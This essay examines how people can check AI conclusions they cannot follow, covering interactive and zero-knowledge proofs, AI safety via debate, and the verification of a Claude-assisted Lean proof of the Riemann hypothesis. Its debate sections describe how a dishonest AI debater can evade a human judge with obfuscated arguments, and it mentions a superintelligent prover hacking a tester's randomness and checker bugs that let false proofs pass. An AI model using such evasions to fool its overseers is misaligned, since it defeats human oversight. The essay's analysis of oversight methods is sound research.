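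Carter expects science to be harder to follow than chess, because scientists sometimes replace their basic concepts, while the rules of chess stay the same. People took generations to absorb changes such as the germ theory of disease, and AI systems might make similar changes in months or years. Suppose machines produced one new framework a year and scientists took ten years to learn each one. After a century, scientists learning them one at a time would have learned ten of the hundred, even if Deutsch is right that no framework is beyond human understanding. Different groups could learn different frameworks, but then nobody would understand them all.

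## The view that a conclusion can be checked without being understood

If machines produce ideas faster than people can learn them, people may have to settle for checking the results. Few answers are as easy to check as Weis's factors. But complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work it takes to solve problems, has produced ways to test answers that the tester could never have worked out. In some of these tests, the tester becomes almost certain that an answer is right without learning anything about why.

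### Checking a product without multiplying

A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer requires n multiplications. If n is 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications.

Suppose a machine gives you a matrix C and says that it is the product of A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test this without repeating the work. Toss a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, to get a random list r of n digits. Then see whether:

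A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so the whole test takes about 3n², or 300 million. The two sides always agree if C is correct, and they disagree at least half the time if C contains even one mistake. This is because, once you have tossed every coin except the one for a wrong entry's column, heads on the last coin adds that entry's error to the total for its row, and tails leaves it out. The two totals are different, so they can't both be correct, and at least one result of the last toss exposes the mistake.

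For example, the product of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a machine gives 51 instead of 50, the wrong answer passes the check when the second coin lands tails and fails when the coin lands heads.

After 20 rounds with fresh coins, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, 0.6% of the work of the schoolbook method. The checker has to toss the coins, and only after the machine has given its answer, because a dishonest machine that had r in advance could choose mistakes that cancel out.

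### Three classes of problem

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work grows as the question gets longer. They call growth polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time.
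- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class contains the one before it. Complexity theorists believe that each is also larger, but they haven't proved this.

A yes-or-no question often has a certificate for only one of its answers. If a machine says that a university can schedule its exams without clashes, it can show you the timetable, but if it says that no such timetable exists, it may have nothing short to show you. You might still be able to check that answer by asking the machine questions.

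### Questions with unpredictable answers

A colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows her a ball again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see a difference, she will always be right. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can accept that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference and doesn't know which ball is red.

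He has learned only that she can tell which ball he is holding up. If one ball had a scratch on it, or if she could see his hands in a mirror, she would pass the test even if both balls were red. He has to rule out such possibilities himself. If he can, he has good grounds for believing something about colour that he could never be taught to see.

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a mathematical version. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of about 10,000 points are different, rather than the same network with its points relabelled. Arthur can't check every relabelling, because listing them all would take more room than there is in the observable universe. Instead, he secretly chooses one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks Merlin which one he started with. Merlin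 can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same.

Aaronson points out that the mathematics of this test protects Arthur only if Merlin can't look into his study and see which network he chose. That physical assumption would be harder to defend if Merlin were a superintelligence, which might hack the computer that scrambles the labels or learn to predict its random numbers.

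### What an alien could prove about a board game

In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more powerful way to ask random questions. Adi Shamir used it to show that, for every problem in PSPACE, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a tester who has only polynomial time of a correct answer, and the tester will almost certainly catch a prover who lies.

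The main idea is the sum-check protocol, which Aaronson (2008) sketches in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes. The prover claims to know what a formula adds up to over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many for the tester to add up, but the method is easier to follow with two:

f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

The four settings give 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the true total is 11. Suppose the prover says it is 12.

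1. The tester asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), written as a formula in x. The correct formula is 5x + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover needs them to add up to 12, so it has to send a false formula, such as 6x + 3.
2. The tester picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for x, say 7. The false formula gives 45, where the correct one would give 38. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the prover had at most one chance in 1,000 that the formulas would agree.
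3. The prover now has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) is 45. The tester asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The correct one is 10y + 14, but the prover has to send another false one, such as 17y + 14.
4. The tester picks a random y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 82, but the tester can work out f(7, 4) directly and gets 54.

A prover who lies about a large sum has to defend the lie with another lie about a smaller sum each time, until the tester can do the remaining calculation alone. With 100 variables, this takes 100 rounds.

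Aaronson applies the theorem to a superintelligent alien who comes to Earth and says that White can always win at chess. We could turn chess into a game about formulas, in which our best strategy is to move at random. If the alien beat our random moves, we should believe that it could beat any player. In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, he tells a similar story, which he learned from Steven Rudich. A bearded man on a street corner claims to be God and says that nobody can beat him when he plays White. A bystander objects that the crowd could never be sure, because there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe, but a short series of random questions would be enough.

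The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with size, so it applies to chess generalised to a board of n by n squares. The blog post *Heh* (2008) explains that a single alien might be unable to convince us about generalised chess if games can go on indefinitely, because that problem is probably outside PSPACE. The alien could convince us if the rules limited the number of moves to a polynomial in n, or if the game were Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

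Proving that White can win from a given position also doesn't prove that the alien plays perfectly. To show that, *Heh* relies on a theorem by Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow. For games like Hex, we can draw random positions in such a way that anyone who can judge most of them correctly can, with some extra computing, judge every position. We could therefore test the alien on random positions, ask it to prove each answer, and, if it succeeded, conclude that no position was too hard for it. A track record can prove this much only because of the mathematical structure of these games, and nobody has found a similar structure in economics or medicine.

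### Conviction without insight

The colour-blind man learned only that the balls were different. Computer scientists call this kind of demonstration a zero-knowledge proof. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that any mathematical statement with an ordinary proof also has a zero-knowledge proof of similar size, if certain codes are unbreakable.

The prover first turns the ordinary proof into the solution of a puzzle, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She colours the map, covers every country and lets a sceptic uncover two neighbours. Then she swaps the colours at random, perhaps making all the red countries blue and all the blue ones green, and covers the map again for the next round. If she doesn't have a solution, at least one pair of neighbours must match. On a map with 1,000 borders, the sceptic has at least one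 chance in 1,000 of finding such a pair in each round, so after 14,000 rounds the prover has less than one chance in a million of escaping detection. If she does have a solution, the sceptic sees two different colours every time but never learns how to colour the map. Over the internet, encryption replaces the covers, so the method depends on the encryption being secure.

Aaronson imagined a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis but was afraid that other experts would steal the credit. She could make them statistically certain that she had a proof while revealing nothing about it except an upper limit on its length.

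Anyone who thinks good grounds for a belief must include some idea of why it is true has to explain what is wrong with the experts' grounds. The experts are very unlikely to be mistaken, and their grounds don't depend on the mathematician's honesty. But they can't pass these grounds on. A recording of the session would prove nothing to anyone else, because the mathematician and the experts could have agreed on the questions beforehand. The proof is not transferable by Easwaran's standard, and anyone who doubts it has to question the mathematician personally.

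### Debate between machines

Most arguments are in ordinary language and can't easily be turned into formulas or maps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and each is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three say only experiments can settle.

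In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide the debate by checking whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing every destination in the world.

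Irving and colleagues also showed how much a debate could settle in theory if both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program. If the program has to answer questions alone, it can deal with problems in P. If a machine can offer it an answer x to check, it can deal with problems in NP. If an opponent can then make an objection y, the machine wins only when:

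there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts x

Each further reply adds a "there is" or "for every". If the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

For example, Alice might claim that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are below 500 and how many are from 500 up. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half in two and continue. After about ten rounds, Alice is defending a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds.

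A single prover can already convince a tester of anything in PSPACE, so the second machine does not increase the range of problems that can be checked. But because Bob looks for the lie, the judge doesn't need random numbers or algebra, and the method might also work for arguments in words. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

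A debate could also save the judge a great deal of reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, considered a calculation of s simple steps, each of which combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two results that went into it. The number of binary digits the judge needs to read is at most:

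log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tried debate with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

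They illustrated it with the challenge number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 must be prime because it has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ones, the honest debater still doesn't know which one contains a factor.

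Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument. They were more worried about physics questions, for which they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, he sees 20 correct steps, as he would if the argument were sound. He also hears much the same debate whether or not the argument is sound, with one side saying there is probably no mistake and the other saying there probably is one.

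They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust little more than what the debater could verify by going through the whole argument, which is a much smaller range than PSPACE. They also thought that experts can justifiably be confident about many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, because their confidence comes from experience.

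One solution is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. The other debater points to one step, and the judge checks it. But the full argument could be very long. If a machine solved a problem in 10,000 steps, and each took another 10,000 steps to explain to a human, the full argument would have 100 million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, considers letting the debaters expand only the step in dispute, which would take about 20,000 steps in total. However, the second debater would then have to know which of the machine's 10,000 steps to dispute, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

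### Debating probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to identify which are false. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one a human can judge.

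Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it will probably be true, so Bob's figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error will probably shrink to about one point. Since her reward depends on the size of his error, she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

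Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can, on average, keep her from benefiting in this way. But their upper limit on the work Bob needs to do grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes at each stage, so in practice she can make only a few at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if she knows whether each smaller claim is true and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable, because 100 of the favourable studies would have to be overturned before it became false. A 600-step proof is much less stable if a mistake in any one step would ruin it.

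If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, she will lose the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones. The protocol is therefore better at rejecting false conclusions than at accepting true ones. It helps least with long arguments in which every step must be correct, which are the ones people most need help checking. It also doesn't help a machine that recognises the right answer from experience but can't break its reasons into claims it knows to be true.

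The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which came from how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

If people could somehow establish that a machine never makes mistakes, they would not need to check its answers one by one. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that such a machine would be unable to solve some problems that humans can solve. Their result depends on strict definitions of three terms:

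- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They showed that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a program asks the system whether that same program will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. If the system gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

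An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false. So it gives another answer, and the program stops. People who trust the system can prove that the program stops, but the system can't tell them so. If its developers train a new version to deal with the program, someone can write another program that queries the new version about that program's own behavior.

The system's failure is less serious than it sounds, because the human proof assumes that the system is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the program may run forever. The humans have therefore shown only that the program stops if the system is accurate. The system could truthfully give the same answer, but it fails because the definition requires an answer without the "if". Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general, and they point out that an accurate system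 could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

They also considered systems that give probabilities and only have to be right to within 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes its own calculations, some program has at least a 99% chance of stopping, but the system never gives an answer about it. These results rule out a machine that is never wrong, that people know is never wrong, and that can solve every problem people can, but they don't stop anyone from trusting a machine on ordinary questions.

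### Questions with no known check

All these methods need a precise question. Freivalds' test works because mathematicians agree on what a matrix product is, and the alien can prove its claim about Hex because the rules determine who has won. A formal proof in Lean is also a certificate, but it certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the question people meant to ask.

Debate is supposed to deal with vaguer questions by relying on human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer should leave out studies with clearly flawed methods, and someone has to decide what counts as a clear flaw. In the mathematical model, the human judge's answer to such a question is correct by definition. The theorems therefore show that a debate can reach the conclusion people would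 reach if they had time to judge every step, but not that this conclusion is true. If most people would misjudge a certain kind of flaw, a perfect debate would include the same mistake.

Even a precise question may have no short check that anyone knows of. Suppose a machine gives you a route through 1,000 cities. You can confirm that it is shorter than yours by adding up the distances, but the machine may have no short proof that no shorter route exists. The sum-check protocol could in principle settle the matter, but the machine might have to do an astronomical amount of computing to answer your questions. Though far more capable than we are, a superintelligence would still fall far short of the prover in Shamir's theorem, which has unlimited computing power.

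Other questions don't involve a calculation. Historians who disagree about why the Roman Empire fell could ask a superintelligence for the best explanation. To check its answer by any of these methods, they would first have to agree on what makes one explanation better than another, which is often what they disagree about.

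## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians agree far more easily than historians about what counts as an answer. Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, before anyone understood it.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, and near a trillion about one in 28. If you add up these proportions for all the numbers below a million, you get an estimate of 78,628 primes. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

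*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the primes never stray too far from this expected pattern. More exactly, the error in the expected number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x. The square root of a trillion is a million, so an error of 38,000 is well within bounds. But counting primes could never prove the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every x.

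Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value only for some s, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is ½. These other zeros control the errors in the prime count. If one of them had real part 0.6, the error would grow at least roughly as fast as x^0.6.

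Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold without that condition. Alpöge also proved a generalised version, which covers the primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

### What Alpöge released

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this is about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean users' shared library of formal mathematics, and that only one file contained comments.

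There was no readable paper. In a four-page announcement, Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had generated a prose version, which he called "slop", and wrote that it had passed 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He thought it would be inappropriate to post this version, so he released only the code.

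He said he chose the general approach. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a different setting, and he looked for a way to adapt one of those proofs to ordinary whole numbers. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, using a branch of number theory in which he said he had little mastery.

At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines of Lean would take about 47,000 hours, or almost 24 years for someone who read eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Understanding what a line is for would often take longer than ten seconds.

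### How the community checked it

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does all the code compile, so that Lean accepts every file without an error?
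3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other statement with the same name?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the checker?

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks at MIT as they finished. All 175,187 modules had compiled by the afternoon of the first day. He then had Lean list the axioms that the main theorems depended on, because a cheat could add the hypothesis as an axiom or leave a gap, which Lean would also list as an axiom. Lean listed only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses. One of them is the axiom of choice, which lets you pick a member from any collection that has members.

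To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proved and found a match.

The fourth question concerns the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks each step. Trust in the result depends on it. Sutherland exported the whole proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file of plain data so that nothing in Alpöge's code could interfere with the checking. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the file in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five modules and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit.

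Dozens of people compiled the code and produced identical exports. Anyone with a big enough computer could also download the file and run a checker without Claude. This matters because Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, so a suspicious reader might worry that Claude was checking its own work.

### What people still had to judge

A person still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses the intended claim. In the Riemann proof, that means reading about twenty of the 17 million lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*.

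In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib's definition assigns one, about −0.977. An early version of the statement had no exception for 1, and Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the assigned value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference.

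Buzzard gives a simpler example of a faulty statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If you state this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed.

At least nobody could prove that version. When a formal statement is too strong, the failure to prove it tends to expose the mistake, but a statement that is too weak can be proved without anyone noticing the error. If someone had accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to n = 3, a case known for centuries, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of it, and people might have mistaken the result for a proof of the full theorem. The faulty definition of "prime" that DeDeo and Duede describe, which no number satisfied, was dangerous for the same reason.

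The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it is short and experts had already gone over Mathlib's version. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that they were right was that the theorem had turned out to be provable.

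People can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought it did.

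Even when the final theorem is right, the code may not support the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof OpenAI published for its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying prose proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no prose, but anyone who now writes an explanation of his proof will have to make sure it matches the code. *Riemann Hypothesis* (Number 10, 2026) reports that critics called some of the intermediate definitions in Alpöge's code vacuous. That can't undermine the theorem, whose statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, but it could mislead someone who reads the code to find out why the theorem is true.

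### The false disproof of July 2026

Four months earlier, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. It passed the Lean kernel, although nobody had disproved the conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

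*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the fault to make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so someone could have used the fault to make Lean accept an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

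The disproof had also passed nanoda, because of an unrelated fault. Nanoda's developer had fixed that fault a week before, but an older version had checked the disproof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared independent checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails to start when your own car breaks down. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, since the disproof needed two different faults to pass two different programs.

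The value of a second checker depends on how independent it is of the first. If each checker had one chance in 1,000 of missing a given false proof, and their faults were unrelated, both would miss it one time in a million. If they shared a design, the chance of both missing it could be close to one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure would also not apply if a prover searched for a false proof that both checkers would accept. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean in this way without being asked, but he thought a better defence was needed because of the many newly discovered bugs.

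Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, the checker's design therefore rules out accepting a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The remaining risk is a fault in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions. Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language so that the same fault would be unlikely to affect both.

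Using Lean to verify a program that checks Lean's proofs is somewhat circular. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, worry that people will end up depending on verifiers that nobody can verify. Checkers can't remove that dependence completely. But for the Riemann proof to be wrong because of a checking fault, the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche would all have to fail on the same file, and the faults that made Lean and nanoda fail in July had been fixed. It would take much less of a coincidence for a mistake in a long human proof to go unnoticed.

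### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what people know when a computer has checked a proof. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases. A computer took over a month to check them, and no human has ever checked them by hand.

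Two years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the theorem was empirical, like knowledge from an experiment. We believe the theorem partly because we trust carefully written programs to give correct results, and pure reasoning can't establish that they do.

Tyler Burge disagreed, comparing the computer to memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers that she proved a step that morning, and carries on. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, without first testing her memory or making its reliability a premise in her proof. Appel and Haken's computer did what they would have done, only faster, so Burge thought they could rely on its reasoning in the same way, unless they had grounds to suspect a malfunction. On this view, their knowledge was a priori, meaning that it rested on reason rather than experience.

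Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept this argument but deny that it extends to modern AI. Suppose a neural network has sorted maps correctly in every test and now classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. Its track record would give us strong evidence for the theorem. But we don't know what procedure the network follows, so we can't say that it has done our reasoning for us. Burge said much the same of a human genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

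However, if the AI writes its proof in a formal language, we can run a checker that works through the steps as a human would. Duede and Davey conclude that we can then have a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if the AI is completely opaque and no one could read the proof. The knowledge comes from the checker, whose workings we understand. Their conclusion seems hard to reconcile with De Toffoli and Duede's view that a proof must be intelligible to justify belief.

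The Riemann proof fits Duede and Davey's description almost exactly. If Claude had only announced that the hypothesis was true, people would have had to judge the claim by Claude's record. Because it wrote the proof in Lean, where a computer could check it, neither its record nor its honesty mattered.

It is less clear whether the resulting knowledge is a priori. Burge lets us rely on a computer as long as we have no reason to doubt it, and the July bug was a reason to doubt Lean. People restored their confidence by fixing the bug, writing new checkers in different languages and repeating the test on many machines, which looks much like repeating an experiment. Duede and Davey could reply that these tests only establish that the checker carries out our reasoning, and that this reasoning is still what supports the theorem. Tymoczko's view seems to fit better with how mathematicians behaved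 in November. But he never denied that people knew the four colour theorem, so on either view people can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why.

### What else a proof is for

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. The history of the four colour theorem shows why correctness might not be necessary. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that turned out eleven years later to be flawed, but Appel and Haken built on his method.

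Weatherall and Wolfson draw on the philosopher Yehuda Rav to show that correctness isn't sufficient. Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs, and the oracle would take away their reason to look.

Rav's oracle would only have said that the Riemann hypothesis is true, whereas the Lean files contain every step of an argument that people can study and reuse. The oracle's answer would have been enough, though, for the theorems that assumed the hypothesis.

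In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating it into textbooks, often in a much better form than the original. People used to treat the first stage as a stand-in for the rest, because whoever found a proof usually understood it. AI can now complete the first two stages without the other three. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it.

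By that standard Alpöge published too early, as he more or less admitted. Tao's word "incomplete" is about what mathematicians should value and reward, and doesn't imply that the theorem is in doubt. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł was harsher, telling Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the Lean proof "doesn't answer it at all".

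### A readable proof that nobody has verified

A second proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared the same day. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil said in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish the text, but he changed his mind because of Alpöge's announcement.

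Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*. Number 10 quotes Conrad as saying that the draft was still "undergoing major revision" before experts could judge whether the method works. Quanta Magazine adds that an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed and that many number theorists were waiting for further scrutiny.

So mathematicians could trust Claude's proof, although they couldn't follow it. Specialists understood Masullo's proof but were not yet sure it was correct. If his method works, people may learn from it why the hypothesis is true without learning anything about Claude's argument.

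### How far people have got with the machine's proof

On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. Tao expected digesting it to take some time.

The code shrank much faster than most people expected. Volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but that removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools it needed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition proves the same five theorems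 and that six kernels accepted it.

| Version | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | almost 24 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 5 working months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 5 working weeks |

Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two. The original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

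Yu and Jia had predicted that machine proofs would be hard to compress in this way, because they might lack the layers of lemmas and key ideas that let people summarise a human proof. But more than 99% of the lines in this proof were unnecessary. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore poor evidence that the theorem is beyond human understanding. A short proof can still be hard to understand, and Sernau's readable edition is four times as long as his compact one.

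The outline of the argument is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a bound only slightly larger than the square root of x. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would eventually make such a sum exceed the bound, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with real part less than ½, since each would have a mirror image with real part greater than ½.

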